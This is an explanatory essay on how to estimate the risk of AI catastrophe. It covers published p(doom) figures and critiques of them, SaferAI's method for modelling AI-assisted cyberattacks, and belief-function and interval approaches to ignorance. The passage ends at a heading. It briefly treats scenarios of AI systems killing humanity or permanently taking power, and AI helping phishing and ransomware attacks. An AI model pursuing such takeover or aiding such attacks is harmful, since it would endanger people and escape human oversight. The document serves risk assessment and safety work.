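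Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after AI became powerful. The participants differed on how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' median estimate was 2045.

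These answers came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Bayes's rule shows why people who start with very different probabilities can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence. The rule multiplies a person's prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If everyone accepted that an observation was ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not, a person at 0.1 per cent should move to about 1 per cent, and a person at 25 per cent to about 77 per cent. In practice, they may also disagree about how much more likely the observation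 is.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they have the same prior beliefs and the probability each now holds is common knowledge between them. These two groups had different priors, which explains how they could still disagree but does not show which group was right.

The debate may still have been useful despite the small shift. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among participants in scientific projects that pair opponents in this way, about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. In the AI study, the stated probabilities showed how large the disagreement was, and the follow-up questions helped identify where much of it lay. But the researchers had chosen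 people who disagreed strongly, so the gap may not be typical of experts.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported Coxon and wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people learned for the first time that AI researchers discussed such numbers.

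The table sets Hubinger's estimate beside others, including two from public figures that Axios reported in the same article.

| Who | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Irving | About 50% | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone |
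| Carlsmith, 2022 revision | Above 10% | AI systems take power from humanity permanently by 2070, with catastrophic results |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | The same |

Several critics objected to using a number at all. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the practice as making up a number to avoid keeping many considerations in mind. Shendruk argued that the 10 per cent made a wild claim sound scientific. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that most people assume a figure from a senior researcher is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Hinton similarly admitted to CNN that such estimates are "just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

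Defenders often answer that a probability only reports a person's own belief. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts that forecasters talk this way among themselves but thinks the answer is inadequate in public. Most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts or the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed the 0.05 per cent chance of a portfolio's collapse, even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests that researchers explain where their numbers come from. This would answer the complaint about false authority, but labelling a number as a guess would not give it a better basis.

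Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also said current risks were low. This is consistent with the 10 per cent estimate, because most of the danger over a decade could come from systems that nobody has built yet. For the same reason, a developer could not use Hubinger's estimate as the risk of releasing its next model.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries to reason towards a view in public. He explains that he agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute without knowing how worried to be. He sorts the arguments into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people immediately, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on.

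By this standard, Gowers's own earlier objections belonged to the first layer. In a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, Gowers mainly argued that an AI system would have to want things before it could want to kill people. Gowers has since read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and now tells readers who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons that they need answers to the known replies. Gowers is still too uncertain to urge a particular position on anyone.

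Gowers also gives a calculation that does not require agreement on p(doom). If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether the probability starts at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, but someone still has to estimate how much their work would lower it.

### What one number leaves out

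People who give the same probability may be talking about different events. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes are meant in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a phrase from the AI researcher Samuel Marks. The time period also matters. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 per cent over a decade would be about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent between 2022 and 2070 would be about 0.2 per cent a year.

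The sceptical and concerned groups' estimates moved much closer together when the researchers changed the event than they did over eight weeks of debate. After the debate, their median probabilities of extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 still differed by a factor of about 170. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were 30 and 40 per cent. Estimates therefore depend heavily on the event in question, a problem forecasters can solve by defining the event carefully. The study, for example, counted a collapse only if the population stayed below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

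A single figure also does not show how much evidence supports it, as with the 50 per cent given to both the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that an expert's 25 per cent may rest on plenty of evidence or almost none. Defenders reply that experts can publish their reasons along with the number, as Carlsmith did. They can add that, for a choice the developer must make today, a well-supported 25 per cent and a poorly supported one call for the same action if all that matters is how good or bad the outcomes are on average. The amount of evidence matters more when the developer can wait and learn more before deciding.

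An estimate may also be unstable. Carlsmith reported that the central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent with mood and whichever considerations came to mind, and that low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. One remedy is for forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The forecaster's estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it did not. Their weighted average is 25 per cent, as coherence requires.

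Whether the instability matters depends on the decision. A developer with a limit of 1 per cent would reach the same answer using almost any of the estimates Carlsmith gives as his mood varies. With a limit of 5 per cent, the answer would depend on his mood when he gave the estimate.

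## The view that risk should be built up from a causal model with a distribution on every part

Carlsmith multiplied six judgements to get one probability, and the result could change by a factor of ten depending on his mood. Engineers who assess reactors and aircraft also multiply probabilities, but they follow a particular accident step by step, use measurements where they exist, and give each number a range. Some researchers think AI developers should do the same. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for this in December 2025 and tried it on cybercrime.

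The method applies the argument of Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, that a risk model needs both scenarios and estimates. The scenarios have to come first, because nobody can say how much one event raises the chance of another without saying how the two connect. Touzet and colleagues take this point from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell.

Numbers also let analysts compare AI with other industries. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that this is once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They add that a numerical prediction can be useful even when it is wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in losses from cybercrime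 and losses stay flat, they know to look for a mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" losses could fit either result. Touzet and colleagues warn, however, that people tend to give a precise-looking number more weight than its basis deserves.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a hospital permanently loses its patient records if an intruder gets into the network AND the backups fail. The intruder can get in with a stolen password OR through a software flaw. The analyst continues downwards until every branch ends in an event whose probability somebody can estimate. The tree also gives the smallest combinations of events that cause the disaster, which engineers call minimal cut sets. In this example, they are a stolen password with failed backups, and a software flaw with failed backups. Better backups would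 therefore protect the hospital against both.

An event tree starts from one event and works forwards. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes, and its safeguards are too weak. The tree splits on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks and, if they don't, whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. The branches end in outcomes from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. If the probabilities along the worst branch were 0.5 for adapting the model, 0.1 for escaping detection and 0.02 for reaching infrastructure, the branch would have a probability of 0.001. Each figure has to assume that the earlier events on the branch have happened.

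Engineers often combine an event tree for the sequence of an accident with a fault tree for each safeguard that might fail during it.

### Splitting an attack into parts

Murray and colleagues set out six steps, the first of which is to choose scenarios. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack. Established lists of each would give about 560 combinations. The researchers kept those that had precedents and in which AI seemed likely to help, dropped unrealistic ones such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and ended with nine. This selection favours familiar crimes, a bias they accept because they look only one year ahead and expect new kinds of attack to make up a small part of the risk in that time.

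The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

AI could affect each factor differently. It might bring in newcomers, speed up experienced criminals, improve attacks, or help a gang extract a larger ransom. The researchers split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data.

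Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts may imagine a different attack at each step, and multiplying their estimates may then give a figure for an attack that nobody would carry out. Murray and colleagues therefore do not split a step when there are data on its outcome but not on its mechanism.

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using incident reports, industry statistics and past cases. These data are often poor, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the team estimated a 50 per cent chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines, with a range of 20 to 90 per cent, and noted that the sources were weak.

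To see whether an expert reviewer would catch errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. It raised one from 50 per cent to 85, and the reviewer suggested 60. It cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90 per cent to 25, and the reviewer did not expect that step to be much of an obstacle. It raised the third from 70 per cent to 90, and the reviewer said only that the estimates felt a little high. The reviewer leaned towards the original figure each time, but this was one person, who knew that some values might be false, and the changes were large.

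### From a benchmark score to an estimate

The fourth step is to choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues regard trials with human participants as better evidence than benchmarks, but these trials are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues settled on benchmarks because developers can run them cheaply on every new model.

The researchers used two benchmarks for cyberattacks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and records the fastest human team's time on each. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the leading AI systems solved just over half of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench.

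In the fifth step, experts estimate how a given level of AI skill would affect an attack. The organisers ask them to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete a given step of the attack. Their answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve, and analysts can later use it to read off a value for a new model without consulting the experts again. This partly solves the problem of evidence going out of date. Once models can solve every task, however, the curve no longer covers them, and the experts have to start again with a harder benchmark.

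Placing a real system on the curve requires a further judgement, because systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues placed an OpenAI coding agent that had found five of the BountyBench flaws, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14.

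The experts give their numerical judgements through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. SaferAI uses a version called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then discusses the answers without having to agree, each expert privately gives a second answer, and the organisers combine the second answers. To reduce overconfidence, the organisers ask for the lowest plausible value of each number, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within the range.

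Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI skill, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, because making such a step certain to succeed would multiply the probability of the whole attack by at most 1.18.

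### Combining the parts

The sixth step is to combine the estimates. Where an attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities (an AND gate). Where any one of several routes is enough, the analyst works out the chance that they do not all fail (an OR gate):

P(all k steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

P(at least one of m routes succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

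In the first formula, each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The second formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. Murray and colleagues arrange the parts in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. They leave out the term that analysts often add for routes nobody has modelled.

A hypothetical attack on a small company shows how the formulas work. A gang tries to get in by phishing, which works 20 per cent of the time, and through a software flaw, which works 10 per cent of the time. Once inside, it has to run malicious code (50 per cent chance of success) and gain control of the network (70 per cent).

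P(gets in) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

P(attack succeeds) = 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.098

If trying one route would alert the company and rule out the other, the gang would choose phishing, and its chance of success would fall to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7 per cent. SaferAI has a separate "CHOICE" gate for such cases. If the gang can try both routes, and an AI system raises the success rate of phishing to 30 per cent and that of running the code to 60 per cent, the attack's chance of success rises to (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) × 0.6 × 0.7, or 15.5 per cent, about 1.6 times the chance without AI.

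None of these probabilities is known exactly, so the analyst replaces each with a distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). With α and β both equal to 5, it centres on 50 per cent and is fairly wide. With both equal to 50, it has the same centre and is much narrower.

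Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with a most likely value m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

If a gang most likely makes 6 attempts a year, and certainly makes between 2 and 22, the mean is 8. In practice, the researchers choose a and b to fit the range and confidence the expert gave.

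The analyst then uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one random value from every distribution, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The invented attack might have these inputs:

| Step | Distribution | Most likely value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing works | Beta(2, 8) | 12.5% | 20% |
| The software flaw works | Beta(2, 18) | 5.6% | 10% |
| The malicious code runs | Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 50% |
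| The gang gains control | Beta(7, 3) | 75% | 70% |

The mean chance of success is still 9.8 per cent, but about nine in ten draws fall between 2.5 and 21 per cent. Multiplying the most likely values instead gives 6.5 per cent. Murray and colleagues note that people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, so multiplying the experts' best guesses here would understate the mean by a third.

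In each run, the computer takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10 per cent chance of success while another gives each 50 per cent. Multiplying each expert's own values gives 1 and 25 per cent for the whole attack, which average 13 per cent. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 30 per cent per step and 9 per cent for the whole attack, which hides the fact that one expert is pessimistic about both steps.

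### Why one loop is not enough

In 1996 Paté-Cornell described six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty, which Touzet and colleagues summarise.

| Level | What the analyst provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard |
| 1 | The worst case for the whole population |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit on harm to the groups most likely to suffer it |
| 3 | One best estimate, such as a mean or a median |
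| 4 | One risk curve, with the probability of at least each amount of harm |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far the sources of evidence disagree |

A developer can stop at level 1 if the worst case is tolerable. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the upper levels in high-stakes decisions about AI, because a level 4 curve mixes chance variation with lack of knowledge. Only level 5, the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick had proposed, separates the two.

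SaferAI's simulation does not reach it. The simulation has a single loop, and all its randomness represents uncertainty about the inputs. Its output is a distribution over the average annual harm, which amounts to a level 3 estimate with a range around it. This can support a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but not, by itself, the claim that damage has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion in a particular year, because damage varies from year to year around its average.

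Separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty takes nested loops. Suppose a gang makes ten attempts a year, and analysts find it equally credible that each attempt has a 2 per cent or an 18 per cent chance of success. With a single loop, they would learn that the average is either 0.2 or 1.8 successful attacks a year. With two loops, the outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty by drawing one of the two rates, and the inner loop represents aleatory uncertainty by simulating many years of ten attempts at that rate.

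| What the analysts do | Chance of at least one successful attack in a year |
|---|---|
| Assume a rate of exactly 10 per cent | 65% |
| Pool all the simulated years (level 4) | 52% |
| Keep the years for each rate apart (level 5) | 18% or 86% |

A board that saw only the 52 per cent figure might attribute the uncertainty to chance. If it saw the separate results, it would know that learning the true rate could change its decision. Murray and colleagues left nested loops out of this first version to keep it simple, but list them as a possible extension.

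### Nine cyberattacks

The nine scenarios range from invoice diversion by an amateur to theft of weapons designs by a state's best hackers. For each, Murray and colleagues estimated the expected annual losses without AI, with the best systems of October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks. They assumed attackers had unrestricted access to the AI system, and they did not model how defenders would respond. A developer with working safeguards would have to multiply the result by the probability that attackers get past them.

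Expected losses were higher with the 2025 systems in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with the hypothetical system. The largest increase from the 2025 systems was in the amateur phishing scenario, which the estimators attributed to AI's help with researching victims and writing personalised emails. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to infer it from performance on hacking tasks.

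In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected losses fell at least slightly with the 2025 systems. One explanation is that the estimators expected unreliable AI tools to mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other is that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 21, giving a PERT mean of 5. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 3 but lowers the highest to 7, the mean falls to 3.3, although the estimator meant to report an increase.

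No single factor explained the rise in expected losses across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI seemed to increase both the number and quality of attacks, and did not consistently favour amateurs or professionals.

The estimates became more uncertain in almost every scenario as the assumed AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of total losses would change if they knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally, and knowing any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty in place. For example, a trial that measured the success rate of attacks perfectly would not show how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. The ranges in the team's charts cover only the middle half of each distribution, so even perfectly calibrated experts should expect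 the truth to fall outside them half the time.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think comparisons are more useful, for instance to see which step of an attack defenders should concentrate on. Limiting the figures to this use falls short of the method's goals, which include determining whether a developer's model exceeds a risk limit. The researchers publish the numbers anyway so that other experts can say exactly which ones they dispute.

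### Human and simulated experts

The nine human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the team instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, including one who tests large companies' defences by attacking them. A human expert then checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

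The team gave the ransomware scenario to both human and simulated experts, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. An estimator who was 70 per cent lower on the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage would arrive at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 per cent, of the human figure for total losses. In the study, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

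The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which Murray and colleagues suspect may reflect a lack of variety among the profiles. The two groups differed a great deal in the tail of the loss distribution, which matters most for catastrophic risk. When the organisers described a more capable AI system, the humans' distribution of total losses developed a heavier tail of very large values, while the simulated one showed no clear pattern. In some cases the simulated experts expected less help from a system that could solve harder tasks.

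The human answers also had faults. Some experts gave wider ranges, as might be expected, when they found themselves far from the rest of the group, but others hardly adjusted. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a value three times lower than it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill.

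The comparison cannot show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated results for total risk may be systematically too low, and they call for more tests before anyone relies on them. They still see a use for simulated experts, because the human procedure takes up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

### Rare, very large losses

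SaferAI acknowledges in both of its papers that its method is weak on extreme events. The organisers ask experts how uncertain they are about an average, such as the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million. An expert who thought only of typical attacks would say $1 million, and might give a narrow range around it. Running the simulation more times would not help, because it draws only from the ranges the experts supplied.

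Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total losses when the losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare events account for much of the average. They recommend modelling such events separately. The underestimate matters more for engineered epidemics or loss of control than for ordinary ransomware, and the team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control is also difficult to model because there is no baseline without AI to compare it with.

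### Coarse bands

Other researchers in the engineering tradition doubt that experts can supply such detailed numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also trace pathways from an AI system's abilities to harm, but they ask assessors to choose from broad bands. They argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of precision.

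Their scale has nine levels of likelihood. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. Six levels of severity run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A table converts each pair of levels into an overall risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors still break a scenario into steps, such as whether a capability exists, whether someone misuses it, and whether the misuse causes harm. They must also record their evidence and assumptions.

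Assessors can cover more scenarios if they do less work on each. They go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this breadth by saying that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that the resulting choice of scenarios could be overwhelming.

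Probability bands work well for questions such as whether a catastrophe is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. They are less suited to measuring how much AI adds to an existing risk. If a new model raised an attack's chance of success from 15 to 45 per cent, the risk would triple but the scenario would stay in the top band, while a rise from 8 to 11 per cent would move it up a band.

The two methods also treat disagreement among experts differently. SaferAI gives all its experts equal weight, while Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their reasons and then keep the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk. Suppose four assessors put a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth, after discussion, still puts it at 1 in 100. SaferAI's mean would be about 1 in 480, while Wisakanto and colleagues' method would record the level for 1 in 100. A regulator who wants to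 be confident that a system stays below a limit may prefer the highest estimate, but a developer who wants to weigh expected losses against benefits needs the mean.

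## The view that ignorance should be reported separately from probability

A wide distribution and a broad band both express what experts do not know as some form of probability. In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn argues that this suits AI catastrophes badly, because most of the uncertainty about them is ignorance rather than chance. Lohn says policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers to these last two questions need not add up to 100 per cent, and any shortfall represents ignorance.

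### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief in rolling a star and the upper figure, 4/6, its Plausibility. Someone asked for a single probability might still answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

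Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. The theory spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes, so evidence that cannot tell a star from a blank puts its weight on "star or blank". Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the definitions, where m(B) is the weight on a set B:

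Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

For a question with two answers, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of a catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. If the question is whether the die will land on a star, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

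Lohn also borrows a courtroom example from Shafer. A witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt and 0 in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation provides no information either way. In ordinary probability, an 80 per cent probability of guilt would mean a 20 per cent probability of innocence.

### One Belief, two probabilities

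Lohn recovers a probability from a triplet by leaving the ignorance out:

p = C / (C + N)

An expert's estimate of 25 per cent could then stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0] or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out. The second has almost no evidence in either direction and so assigns a catastrophe a plausibility of 0.997.

The sceptical and concerned groups of forecasters began their 2023 debate with median probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. Lohn shows that they could have held the same Belief:

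| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

If these were their triplets, the groups would agree on the case for catastrophe but not on how much is known against it. However, nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn doubts that their Beliefs were equal. The concerned group cited the extinction of less intelligent species, which is an argument for catastrophe and should raise C.

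The notation is useful for objections like METR's. METR rejected the support for Anthropic's rating of "very low" but didn't propose another rating. Suppose a developer's triplet is [0.001, 0.95, 0.049], and a reviewer thinks the developer's safety argument justifies only half of the 0.95 belief that there will be no catastrophe. The reviewer's triplet is then [0.001, 0.475, 0.524]. Belief in a catastrophe is still 0.001, but the Plausibility of a catastrophe has risen from 0.05 to 0.525.

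### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe, and combines them by two rules. Both rules begin by multiplying the experts' weights:

C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

N = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂

I = I₁I₂

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

K is the conflict, the weight on combinations in which one expert is certain of a catastrophe and the other is certain there will be none. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides C, N and I by 1 − K so that they add up to 1. Ron Yager's 1987 rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead.

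Suppose first that the experts have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Then C is 0.03, N is 0.68 and K is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

If everything the experts did not assign to catastrophe is instead ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The experts do not conflict, and the rules give the same result. Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1. In a third version, the experts report no ignorance, but Lohn treats each as only 30 per cent reliable, which moves 70 per cent of their weight to ignorance.

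| What the experts' remaining weight means | Dempster: Belief, Plausibility | Yager: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

Belief varies so much because "15 per cent" means different things in the first two rows. In the first row, it means that the expert has more evidence against a catastrophe than for it. The second expert's independent evidence also weighs against a catastrophe, so the combined figure is lower than either expert's. In the second row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. Each has an argument for one that might be sound, and the chance that at least one argument is sound is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32.

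The 0.042 also depends on the experts' starting probability. When neither expert reports any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes's rule with a starting probability of 50 per cent, so it treats any estimate below 50 per cent as evidence against the event. If both experts had started at 1 per cent, and separate pieces of evidence had raised one estimate to 15 per cent and the other to 20, Bayes's rule would put the combined probability at 81 per cent. An analyst who knows only the two final estimates can't choose between these calculations.

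### Intervals and ratings of knowledge

Interval probabilities express ignorance by giving a range. Someone who would pay at most $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe occurs, and would sell it for no less than $30, has an interval of 2 to 30 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits C. A. B. Smith (1961) with questioning de Finetti's assumption that the two prices must be equal, and Peter Walley (1991) with building a full theory without it.

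Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest that evaluators of AI systems use probability intervals. Instead of putting the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at 40 per cent, an evaluator could put it between 25 and 50 per cent, which is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip.

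Analysts update an interval by applying Bayes's rule to every probability in it, which can widen the interval even though they have learned something. If evidence is ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, an interval of 2 to 30 per cent becomes 17 to 81 per cent. An analyst who starts with 0 to 100 per cent will keep that interval whatever the evidence, so intervals are useful only if they start from some initial judgement. Analysts also need a rule for deciding what to do when a developer's risk limit falls inside the interval.

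Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, has written that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk", in a passage Lohn quotes. In practice, however, Aven allows analysts to state a probability if they also rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Under criteria Aven and Roger Flage published in 2009, knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the phenomena are well understood. Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating does not grade the analysts' work. Even a careful assessment rests on weak knowledge if there are few data on the subject.

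With such a rating, Anthropic's board could have seen whether a move from "very low" to "low" reflected a higher best guess of the risk or weaker knowledge. But the rating can't be multiplied or added, and it doesn't show how much more caution a weakly supported 0.1 per cent calls for than a well-supported one. Disagreement among experts alone would probably make every current estimate of an AI catastrophe rate as weak. The ratings would be more informative if applied to the inputs of a risk model, where they could distinguish a well-documented rate of successful phishing from a guess about how much AI raises it.

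Wilson and colleagues found that AI evaluators often omit even the simpler kind of uncertainty. In the studies of fairness in hiring tools that they reviewed, 75 per cent of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

### Conflicting and overlapping evidence

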